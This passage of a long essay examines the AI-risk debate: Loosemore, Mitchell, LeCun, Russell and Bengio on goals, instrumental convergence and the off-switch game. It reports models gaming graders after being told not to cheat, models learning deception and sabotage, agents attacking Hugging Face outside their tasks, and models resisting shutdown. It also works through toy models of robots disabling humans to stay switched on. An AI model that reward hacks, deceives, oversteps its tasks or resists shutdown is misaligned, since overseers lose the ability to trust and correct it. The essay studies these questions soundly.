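Advocates had argued about this for years before Mitchell's article. Their most persistent opponent was Richard Loosemore of Wells College. He set out his case most fully in a conference paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), which attacked scenarios in which an AI that is supposed to make people happy does something monstrous to them. In one, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, the AI rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Another came from Gary Marcus, later a leading critic of such worries, who wrote in the *New Yorker* in 2012 that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip.

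Loosemore pointed out that most people would question the sanity of anyone who proposed the jars, yet MIRI's writers called the machine superintelligent. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had made the same complaint in 2006 about Yudkowsky's example of an AI that learns to value smiling faces and fills the galaxy with microscopic smileys. Hibbard objected that such a machine would be clever enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

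Loosemore's more original argument started from the claim that any intelligent machine would know its own reasoning is fallible. Its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong, it has to cut its searches short, and engineers keep changing how it works. It would therefore have every reason to listen when its programmers said that the happiness plan resulted from a design error. Yet in the scenarios it has to answer "I don't care", as though its conclusions could not be wrong. Loosemore thought no intelligent system could tolerate this contradiction, and that even a badly designed one would notice the problem and modify itself to become safe.

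Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, had answered an earlier version of this case in *The genie knows but doesn't care* (2013). Its superintelligent genie understands perfectly what people meant by their wish, but still pursues the goal they actually gave it. In the comments, a reader distinguished two meanings of "mistake", having a false belief and doing something that people did not want. The reader imagined a program that calculates a tennis ball's path so that it can hit the ball back, but always moves the racket out of the way because of a wrong instruction in its code. Its physics is already excellent, and improving it would only make the program miss more reliably.

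The AI with the jars could be in the same position. It could believe its programmers when they said they had meant something else, and agree that they had written its code badly. None of this would show that any of its beliefs was false, so knowing that it is fallible would not change its mind.

Loosemore's argument works better if the machine has to interpret its goal. Suppose the goal is to bring about whatever the programmers mean by happiness. The plan with the jars then depends on a false belief about what they mean, which an intelligent machine would correct. If the goal is to increase a number that a smile detector produces, there is nothing to interpret. Whether intelligence helps therefore depends on how people specify the goal. Russell's proposal for a machine that is uncertain about human preferences would give it the first kind of goal. He thought engineers would have to build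 in such a goal deliberately, whereas Loosemore expected an intelligent machine to arrive at it by itself.

Bensinger's other argument was that programmers would have to write the first AI's goals with an imperfect understanding of human values and no superintelligence to help them. The machine might later understand those values better than they did, but it would still act on the goals they had written.

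One critic in the comments argued that a machine must already care about having accurate beliefs and making good plans to become powerful, and asked why it would be harder to make it care about doing what people mean. The reply was that getting an AI to care about something is fairly easy, but getting it to care about the right thing is hard. One reason to expect this difference is that accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, so a machine that learns from success will tend to acquire them whatever its designers reward. Doing what people meant brings more reward only when the people or programs giving the reward can tell whether the machine has done it.

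### Two meanings of "intelligent"

In 2021, Mitchell and Russell debated the motion *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks* on the Munk Debates podcast, with Russell arguing for it and Mitchell against. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a post on LessWrong, they spent much of the time on the word "intelligence". Mitchell said that a machine that used up all the energy in the universe to complete a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so nobody should call its intelligence superhuman. Russell replied that a powerful system could have good goals or harmful ones, and that it seems very difficult to put everything people mean by "good" into one objective.

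The post's author thought Russell and Mitchell meant different things by "intelligence". Russell meant the ability to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many possible goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to friendliness or helpfulness. Ordinary English allows both. People might hesitate to call a corporation intelligent if it pursued a rigid, short-sighted goal very effectively, but they might use the word for the way a dog or a horse responds to them. The author concluded that the two did not really disagree about what powerful machines might do.

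That conclusion goes too far, because Mitchell's claim is about how minds develop and could be true or false under any definition of intelligence. If we use "capability" for what Russell meant by intelligence, she was claiming that no machine could become that capable without growing up among people, and that one that did would pick up common sense and ethics in the process.

The ambiguity still causes trouble for both sides. Advocates sometimes define superintelligence to include wisdom and social skill, which makes it easy to believe that it could overpower humanity. But their claim that it could have any goal requires a narrower meaning, in which wisdom excludes judgement about which goals are worth pursuing. They can avoid the inconsistency by talking only about capability, but then they have to show that a machine could become capable enough to overpower humanity without those other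 qualities. If Mitchell counts decency as part of true intelligence, her conclusion is true by definition and implies nothing about the machines that engineers will build.

She argued for the factual claim most clearly in the interview with Harris, a podcast host who was worried about existential risk. She said of the orthogonality thesis, "I just don't believe that at all". She argued that humans most likely have big brains because they have to deal with a complex social world, and that the machines people want will have to deal with it too. A self-driving car, for example, has to predict what a pedestrian will do and why. She would "wager" that no machine could reach human-level intelligence without growing up in a human culture, but she said she might be wrong.

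Humans are the only known example of general intelligence at that level, and they all grew up among other people. This is a reason to take her claim seriously, but one species cannot show whether such intelligence requires social life or just happened to evolve with it. Bundy's comparison with flight suggests some caution, since engineers built aeroplanes without copying birds.

Harris raised sociopaths as a counterexample. Mitchell replied that they have emotions and grew up as other people do, but with some deficit, and that a machine is much further from humans than they are. But she agreed that sociopaths can be fairly intelligent and do great damage. A social upbringing therefore does not guarantee decency, even in humans. When Harris asked whether caring for others was the critical part of socialisation, Mitchell put more emphasis on understanding their goals and motives well enough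 to predict what they will do, an ability that con artists also need.

Mitchell accepted that a badly raised superintelligence could be an existential threat, though a very distant one. This brings her closer to Russell than her article suggests. She had dismissed his plan for machines that learn human values because it treated the machines as passive and programmable, whereas children have autonomy and form their own values. But parents cannot be sure how their children will turn out, and a machine with its own values might not share those of the people who raised it. A commenter on LessWrong made a similar point, that a person may learn exactly what their parents wanted them to want and still prefer something else.

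Harris also suggested a subtler reading of Russell, in which the machine finds a complicated solution with harmful effects that nobody had foreseen, rather than making an obvious blunder such as killing everyone to reduce emissions. Mitchell said she had not seen this subtlety in Russell's arguments but called it "a good counter-argument". Bitcoin's creators were brilliant, she said, but may not have foreseen how much mining it would harm the environment. This weakens her claim that a catastrophe would require a machine without common sense, but it does not help the advocates defend the orthogonality thesis. A machine that does harm through lack of foresight would do less of it if it could foresee more, as the critics had been saying.

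### Can language models follow what people mean?

Language models now allow a partial test of these arguments. Nobody raises them like children, but developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing and then train them to be helpful. Mitchell did not think this was enough. She told Harris that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had no rich internal model of the world and could produce nonsense that no child would say. She did not expect making it bigger to produce general intelligence. Later models made fewer such blunders, and in 2023 they set off a dispute among the advocates.

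In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) recalled a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI used the film *Fantasia* to explain the danger of AI. Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and it carries on until it has flooded the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett observed that GPT-4 generally did what he intended, not just what he literally asked for, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He did not expect near-future AI systems to fail badly at tasks like filling the cauldron.

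Barnett distinguished between an AI understanding human values, reliably telling people which outcomes are good and bad, and caring about bringing the good ones about. He accepted that MIRI had never doubted the first and had always thought the third was hard. But he argued that its members had also expected trouble with the second, and that they should be somewhat more optimistic because GPT-4 was well on the way to achieving it.

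Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any point since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He thought the complexity of human values mattered because it made it harder to get the right goal into a machine's preferences. One of the essays in dispute was his *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, about an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that brings about whatever its user specifies. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks it to move her away from the centre, and it throws her out of the building. The device also makes it extremely unlikely that anyone will ever press its Regret Button, by dropping a burning beam on the user, who has barely begun to reach for it. The story shows how much a simple wish can leave out, but it is poor evidence about a machine that knows what the user meant, because the device has no mind.

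The dispute did expose a problem with Bensinger's argument about timing. One reader told Yudkowsky that he had clearly expected AI to grasp human concepts only around the time it became superintelligent, and that he had been wrong. Barnett quotes one of Yudkowsky's allies acknowledging that they had not expected AI to become so good with language so early. If machines understand people long before they can overpower them, programmers can use that understanding while they can still correct the machines. The critics deserve some credit, because the early advocates' stories are full of brooms and genies that misunderstand simple requests.

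How much this helps is less clear. One sceptic in the thread said an AI could equally well phone a random stranger and ask what is good, which nobody thinks would solve the problem. Others replied that a stranger would be slow and lack context, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision. Another reader suggested that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense, and that the question is whether they still would if they became much more powerful. This reader would be more hopeful if developers could build a model that nobody could talk out of its rules. Framing the issue this way seems better than asking whether a model "really" cares, because researchers can observe what a model does when serving the user and getting a high score require different actions.

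### Models that cheat after being told not to

Researchers have since observed this in programming tests, where models often look for ways to trick the scoring instead of doing the work. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for MIRI, Rogero (2026) collects the evidence and reproduces results that METR published in June 2025. METR added different instructions to a task and recorded how often the model cheated.

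| Instruction added to the task | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating. The rise to 95 percent may be due to chance, since with 20 attempts for each instruction it would be only three more cases of cheating.

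The figures do not prove that the model knew it was disobeying, because it may not have thought of its method as cheating. In a 2026 study of similar behaviour, the models wrote down a justification in 72 percent of cases, which the researcher took as a sign that they often saw the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. But according to Rogero, models sometimes mention in their written reasoning an instruction not to cheat, and then ignore it. OpenAI's researchers also found that models in training had planned to "fudge" a test or written "Let's hack". These notes may not reveal everything that led to the behaviour, but they are hard to read as simple misunderstanding.

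An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is closer to the climate example. The researchers gave versions of OpenAI's model o3 information about what users and developers wanted and about what the automatic grader would reward. When the two conflicted, the model strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. As Bensinger would have predicted, information about what people wanted was not enough to make the model act on it.

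Mitchell's view implies that cheating should become rarer as models gain common sense. The findings Rogero collects are mixed. Cursor, which makes programming software, found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Another test, ImpossibleBench, showed the same pattern except in Anthropic's Claude models. In a third, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. Differences between tasks could explain some of this, but the exceptions suggest that how a company trains its models may matter as much as how capable they are.

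Research by Anthropic may fit one part of Mitchell's argument, that a machine's goals develop along with its other abilities. Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in training also became much more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complicated tasks. It worked better to tell the models during training that they were allowed to exploit the tests, apparently because they were then following instructions. So what a model learns from an action seems to depend partly on what the action means in context, much as it might for a child. But these models had absorbed a great deal of human culture, and learning to cheat still led some of them to behave badly.

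Mitchell could reply that a system which cheats this way is not yet truly intelligent. She may be right by her standard, but the system would still be dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and were capable enough to carry it out.

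## Would designers be foolish enough to leave out safeguards?

Mitchell thought a truly intelligent machine would not kill everyone to meet a carbon target. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, thought no competent engineer would build a machine that might do so. LeCun and Russell argued about this in autumn 2019, in the comments under one of LeCun's Facebook posts.

Domingos's "too stupid" claim was that machines are stupid and people rely on them anyway, while LeCun argued that the designers of a superintelligent machine would not be stupid and so would give it safeguards. Overtrust is a human mistake, so a critic who accepts both views needs to explain why people who already give too much authority to programs that cannot tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag would be more careful with programs that seem to work well. One possible answer is that a superintelligent machine would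 be so plainly dangerous that its engineers would take more care.

### Machines without drives

LeCun's post linked to *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article that he and Tony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, had published in *Scientific American* on 26 September. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors. Like horns and claws, intelligence helps an animal survive but does not make it want to dominate others. They also argued that animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, so AI systems, which did not evolve, have no such instinct and will serve whatever goals people set.

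LeCun and Zador drew their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador concluded that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They worried more about autonomous weapons, lost jobs and failures in life-critical applications. Their worry about failures is close to the "too stupid" claim.

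The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had made the same argument in his book *Enlightenment Now*, in a passage adapted for Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots* (2018). He wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and argued that an engineered mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat.

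AI-risk advocates had already replied to this argument. Torres's *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017) answered Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, who had quoted an earlier version of Pinker's view. Torres said that no serious expert feared an evil or domineering machine, and gave two examples of harm done without malice. Builders destroy ant colonies when they put up houses, although they have nothing against ants. A bulldozer with its throttle wedged forward by a shoe can wreck a city without having any feelings.

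Pinker's distinction between being smart and wanting something is also less reassuring than he thought. If goals are separate from intelligence, a very intelligent machine could have a harmful one, which is roughly what Bostrom's orthogonality thesis states. The argument from evolution shows that natural selection can produce an urge to survive, but it doesn't rule out other sources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had described one in 2008. A machine can achieve very few goals after someone switches it off, so most goals give it a reason to stay on. LeCun and Zador did not discuss this in their article, and the first commenters asked about it.

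### Fetching the coffee

A LessWrong post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the discussion. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that machines with very different objectives will adopt the same subgoals. Elliot Olds, the first commenter, argued that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it making money. Olds said he had never seen LeCun address this point.

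Russell then made the argument with a toy Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions to collect as much reward as it can. The agent's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A human has some chance of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the best plan always includes pressing the button, however small the chance of being switched off. The agent needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to do this.

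Suppose, for illustration, that delivering the coffee is worth 1 and that the human has a 5 percent chance of switching the robot off first. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected value is 0.95. If it disables the human, it is sure to deliver the coffee and gets 1, minus any penalty *c* that its designers have set for disabling people. It therefore disables the human whenever *c* is below 0.05. Russell's version had no penalty, so the robot would disable the human even if the chance of being switched off were one in a million.

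Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, asked LeCun to respond. LeCun was annoyed because Russell had told *Vanity Fair* that LeCun's view of self-preservation was "simply and mathematically false" and that people had explained this to him "in very simple terms". LeCun replied that he understood the argument perfectly well. He thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to design superintelligent machines but "ridiculously stupid" about the objectives they gave them.

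In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker argued that the advocates' scenarios were "self-refuting" because they require designers gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI and idiotic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it.

LeCun's main remedy was to add safeguards to the objective. In the coffee example, the designers could set *c* to 100. Disabling the human would then be worth −99, so the robot would leave the human alone. LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true, but he asked why anyone would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes.

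The difficulty is that the designers have penalised only one way of keeping the robot switched on.

| Plan | Expected value of the coffee | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the human alone | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Disable the human | 1 | 100 | −99 |
| Lock the human out of the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The robot now locks the door. The designers can penalise locked doors too, but they would have to think of every other method before the robot did. Richard Mallah, another participant, wrote that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective. He also said that people have a strong incentive to make money from AI before it is safe enough.

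Zador unintentionally gave an example of a missing caveat. He suggested that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he and others were also trying to avoid a robot that nobody could ever switch off.

In 2017 Torres argued that getting human values 90 percent right may not be enough, just as dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly does not reach someone 90 percent similar to the person you wanted. This seems too pessimistic about ordinary machines, since a car that obeys most of the rules of the road is much safer than one that obeys none. The argument is more plausible for a machine that searches through many plans and picks whichever scores best, because it will pick a plan that violates the missing values if that plan scores higher.

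### LeCun's other lines of defence

Besides penalties, LeCun argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, so people can turn it off. This is true if its job is to fetch a single cup, but a robot whose job is to keep an office supplied for a year would have a reason to stay on all year.

He also thought that only incompetent designers would leave out a way to add terms to a machine's objective when it did something they had not foreseen. Laws and education do this for people, and he expected it to be easier with machines because engineers can alter a machine's objectives directly. But by the same arithmetic as in the coffee example, if there is a 5 percent chance that someone will change the robot's objective from coffee to tea, a robot that values only coffee gains by preventing the change. Engineers can alter the objective if the robot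 does not resist or is too weak to stop them.

LeCun described two more defences in case the objective failed. Even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, and an attacker would not have to be clever to destroy it, just as a virus can kill a person without being intelligent. People could also build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. He said the second machine would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

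Torres had offered a reason to doubt the first of these. A superintelligent program could act without a robot body, through any electronic equipment within its reach, from laboratory instruments to satellites, so people might find it hard to know what to attack. Russell said he found the idea of the second machine terrifying, although he supposed the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio took Russell to mean that the defenders would have weapons and could have badly chosen objectives. LeCun answered that the defenders would be more like police than an army, with authority only over AI systems.

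LeCun later suggested that powerful AI systems could also set the objectives of other powerful systems. He compared them to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one program produces fake photographs, for example, and the discriminator learns to spot them. Bengio, who knew this technique well, said that discriminators tend to be biased. If one stops learning, he said, the program it supervises usually exploits its faults by settling on a single kind of output that gets past it. He thought the problem was not hopeless but needed much more research.

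Zador instead questioned whether killing the human would be the best plan. People might retaliate, or they might have built robots to protect themselves, so an attack would put the coffee at risk. He thought killing everyone would almost never be the best strategy.

Russell answered sarcastically that 2 + 2 still equals 4 even though the answer would change if one of the 2s were a 3. He had said only that pressing the button was best in the model he had defined. Zador replied that a better comparison was finding two numbers that add up to 4. He said Russell's killer robot was like the answer 642 and −638, which is correct but not a natural or likely choice.

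Zador was right that Russell's model left out the risks of attacking people. Suppose that trying to disable the human has a 10 percent chance of provoking others to stop the robot. The attempt is then worth 0.9, less than the 0.95 the robot gets by leaving the human alone, so it has no reason to attack even without a programmed penalty. But if the robot becomes clever enough to reduce the risk of retaliation to 1 percent, the attempt is worth 0.99 and the robot attacks. Zador's objection therefore gives good reason to expect weak machines to behave, but much less reassurance about the superintelligent ones that worried Russell.

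### The objective that Facebook dropped

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who was more optimistic than Russell, agreed that a coffee robot without human values would be dangerous. But she asked why anyone would build a machine not aligned with those values. Russell replied, "That's what we are doing, all the time." He meant the standard model, and again included click-through among his examples.

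Bengio then summarised the argument. LeCun and Zador said that people would be stupid to give machines an instinct for dominance. Russell said that dangerous behaviour could arise without one, from imperfect objectives and instrumental subgoals. LeCun and Zador replied that people would be stupid not to program in laws to protect themselves, while Russell feared that some gap between human values and the machine's objective would always remain for a powerful AI to exploit. Bengio thought the question was whether people could handle this gap. He said it was not clear that they could, but it was reasonable to think they would be able to in the future.

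Bengio suggested that the two sides might tolerate different amounts of risk. Perhaps a 99.9 percent probability of solving the problem would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell. If failure means extinction, the remaining 0.1 percent amounts to almost 8 million expected deaths, since nearly 8 billion people were alive in 2019. Bengio also worried that even if the safeguards worked, someone might leave them out through foolishness or greed for power, a possibility neither side had discussed much.

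LeCun replied to Russell's example of click-through by saying that his employer, Facebook, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also limited the spread of clickbait and given more prominence to posts shared by friends. He wanted to show that people can change objectives quickly when problems appear.

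Russell thought this proved his case, and wrote "QED". He reasoned that Facebook had dropped the objective because it was the wrong one, so the company had built a wrong objective into an extremely powerful platform. He assumed the platform was still optimising some fixed objective, inside a corporation that was itself maximising profit. LeCun called the story unremarkable, saying that bad side effects emerge and people correct them, as they did when early jetliners lost their wings.

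Russell and LeCun were arguing about different parts of the same event. Russell used Facebook's feed to show that clever people do deploy wrong objectives at enormous scale. This weakens the claim that only a very stupid designer would do so, and it is especially awkward for LeCun, who worked for the company. LeCun showed that such people can notice the mistake and correct it, but by his account the correction came years after the first design, and the feed could not stop its engineers from changing it. He also pointed out that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Engineers trained the systems in advance, and the systems then did their tasks without continuing to optimize the objective.

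Pinker had better evidence than LeCun that engineers learn from their mistakes. He wrote that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents had fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers had studied a great many accidents and introduced many rules and design changes in response. The same method would work for AI as long as people survived each failure and could still change the design.

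LeCun also said that threats to humanity's existence "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. Nobody founded the fossil fuel companies to endanger humanity, but they pursued profit, foresaw global warming decades ago and campaigned successfully against action on it. LeCun had already blamed failures like this on law, economics and politics, not on AI. He accepted that efforts to control companies and governments sometimes fail, and called that a much more immediate existential threat than AI.

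By the end, they disagreed about less. LeCun suggested they might all agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that people somehow could not modify. Bengio replied that as companies, governments and perhaps AI systems became more powerful, they could more easily exploit flaws in their objectives, and each flaw would do more harm, leaving people little warning and little time to react.

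### A machine that is unsure of its objective

Three years before the debate, Russell had helped make the formal case for his alternative, a machine that is uncertain what people want, in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper cited a 2015 interview with LeCun for the view that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone programs it to, and set out to test that view.

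An obvious repair in the coffee example is to make being switched off worth 1, the same as delivering the coffee. The robot would then gain nothing by disabling the human, but it would gain nothing by making coffee either, since it could switch itself off and collect the same reward. In 2015, Nate Soares and three colleagues found that adjusting the objective in this way can at best make the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off.

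In the off-switch game, a robot aims to do what is best for a particular human but does not know exactly what that is. When considering an action, it can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

For example, the robot might estimate a 70 percent chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 30 percent chance that it is worth −20.

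- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it defers to a human who knows which case is the true one, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Deferring is better than acting by 6, the expected harm that the human prevents (0.3 × 20). The robot's objective therefore gives it a reason to leave the switch alone, without anyone having to list the forbidden ways of disabling it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot in this game never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and does strictly better whenever it thinks the action might be either good or bad.

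The result depends on the human knowing what the action is worth to her and deciding on that basis, and on the robot believing that she does. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, she would be no more informative than a bolt of lightning, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put it. Deferring to her would then be worth only 0.5, and the robot would do better to act at once.

Real people make mistakes, and how many the robot should tolerate depends on how sure it is. The next table assumes the human is as likely to misjudge a good action as a bad one.

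| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Robot defers if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never strictly better |

A robot with serious doubts should defer even to a rather unreliable person, but one that is almost certain should overrule anybody who is wrong more than about one time in fifty. Sometimes people want a robot to overrule its user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But a robot that is confident and mistaken will overrule competent adults too.

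Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then not know which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justified made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more sharply when it had more actions to choose from. They also noted that their game has only one round and that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide whether to go ahead.

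*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later showed that the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that when human rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough in that model.

The off-switch result improves on LeCun's list of penalties because it gives the machine a reason to accept corrections that nobody foresaw. It still requires sensible designers, who would have to give the machine the right amount of doubt. A company might prefer a more confident machine that interrupts its customers less often, so Mallah's remark about economic pressure applies to Russell's safeguard as well as to LeCun's.

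### How likely is a bad objective?

Alex Turner was trying to prove a theorem about instrumental subgoals when the debate took place, and he later called it "really, really confused". Russell had shown that seeking power can be the best plan, and Zador had said that it hardly ever would be. Turner thought they should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that the machine will learn to seek power, given a particular environment and some beliefs about what objective the machine might have. He did think LeCun and Zador's article had raised one good question, which was why an objective that people choose would have to reward seeking power.

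Such a debate might involve a hypothetical machine that can bring about any one of three outcomes if it stays on, but ends in a fourth if someone switches it off. If designers assigned a value to each outcome at random, one of the first three would be the best in 75 percent of cases, giving the machine a reason to stay on. With 99 outcomes available to a running machine, the figure would be 99 percent. A preference for staying on is therefore not a rare result like 642 and −638, although Zador was talking about the much more extreme case of killing all humans.

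Designers do not choose objectives at random. Suppose they get the objective right nine times out of ten, so that the machine accepts being switched off, and that their failures are effectively random. With three outcomes, a random objective gives the machine a reason to resist 75 percent of the time, so the overall chance is 10 percent of that, or 7.5 percent. LeCun would presumably say that competent engineers fail far less than one time in ten. Russell could reply that they will fail more often as machines take on more complicated tasks. Neither gave a number in the debate.

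### LeCun and Bengio in 2026

LeCun still wants to give machines objectives. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks, says he believes future systems will be objective-driven and have built-in guardrails. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he described a machine that predicts the results of its actions. People specify the state of the world they want, and the machine searches for a series of actions that will bring it about. He expected such machines to work like research assistants, and said "we will still be their boss" even if they become better than people at solving problems.

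LeCun is much less complimentary about the systems other companies are selling. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that almost none of the AI agents then in fashion could predict the consequences of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). This is very close to the "too stupid" claim, and his remedy, a machine that understands the world better, is the one Domingos would have recommended. Russell's objection to the standard model still applies, because a machine that predicts more accurately is also better at achieving a badly chosen goal.

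The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested LeCun's confidence in designers. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

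The first part is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that the agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks. The second part may well be right, but it damages his 2019 argument that people able to build superintelligent machines would not be foolish enough to leave out safeguards. He was now saying that one of the world's leading AI companies had built its safeguards very badly. He could answer that these agents were far from superintelligent and that the incident came nowhere near causing human extinction. The incident is evidence of how careful designers are, but it doesn't show how much harm a more powerful system would do.

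In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio wrote that he had long played down the arguments of colleagues who thought their work was unsafe. He had told himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find solutions in time. He blamed motivated reasoning, and said he could no longer keep it up after ChatGPT came out.

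Bengio now thinks it is safer to build an AI that has no goals of its own. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, posted in September 2026, he described that year's incidents as cases of agents coordinating towards goals "nobody had specified". *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, explains the alternative he and his colleagues there are developing. Most companies train AI to imitate human writing and then reward it for answers that people approve of. Bengio's team argues that this can produce goals no one asked for, because the system either copies human drives or learns to seek approval.

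The proposed "Scientist AI" would only estimate how likely things are to be true. It would learn to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it could explain what people write without adopting their aims. Its training would never reward it for the effects of its answers, which removes one incentive to manipulate people. Separate code that people can inspect would carry out any actions and withhold answers that seemed too risky. Its designers have a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. The argument's value depends on whether real training can meet those conditions.

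Bengio told *Fortune* that he also hopes to use the predictor to supervise more powerful systems, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). This resembles LeCun's idea of a second machine that keeps the first in check, except that Bengio's would have no goals. In the same interview, he warned that AI trained to achieve goals may resist being switched off, as recent models had already done in some experiments. He acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still building autonomous agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs.

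## Did either side answer the other's strongest argument?

In the Facebook debate, LeCun and Russell at least argued with each other. Much of the wider dispute consisted of people answering an opponent who wasn't there, or a weaker version of one who was. Four questions help to sort the good exchanges from the bad:

1. Did the writer quote the opponent accurately?
2. Did the writer restate the view as its holder would?
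3. Did the writer address the opponent's best evidence?
4. Did the writer concede what was right?

The test only shows whether people who read one side would learn what the other side thought, so someone can pass all four parts and still be wrong about AI.

### Replies that named a critic

Russell names none of the main critics in his chapter on the AI debate. Two searches found no review of *Rebooting AI* by an alignment researcher, though one may exist. The searches did not cover replies to Domingos, Bundy, Shane or Mitchell's 2018 article, so some of those may exist too. The direct replies to sceptics that turned up came mainly from MIRI and were more about superintelligence than overtrust.

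The most relevant reply was to Ernest Davis, five years before he and Marcus published their book. Davis reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). He called its opening chapters the best survey of the subject he had seen, but he thought Bostrom had wrongly assumed that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. Bostrom expected a superintelligent machine to relate to humans roughly as humans relate to mice. Davis asked what would follow if the relationship were more like that of an elephant to a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule them.

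Davis also thought ethics was one of the easier problems in AI. He reasoned that a machine that could manipulate people would have to know what they considered moral, and he could not see why it would then be hard to make it follow that morality. He suggested picking admirable people who were dead, so the machine could not change their minds, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

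Rob Bensinger replied in February 2015, in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He called Davis's review one of the more substantive critiques he had seen, but complained that it exaggerated Bostrom's claims. For instance, he objected that Bostrom had never said intelligence could be infinite. This correction was a little unfair, because Davis had added a footnote saying that the size of the universe would limit intelligence. Davis had also predicted that Bostrom would call his single scale of intelligence a simplification, and had argued that the case for a rapid takeoff depended on that scale.

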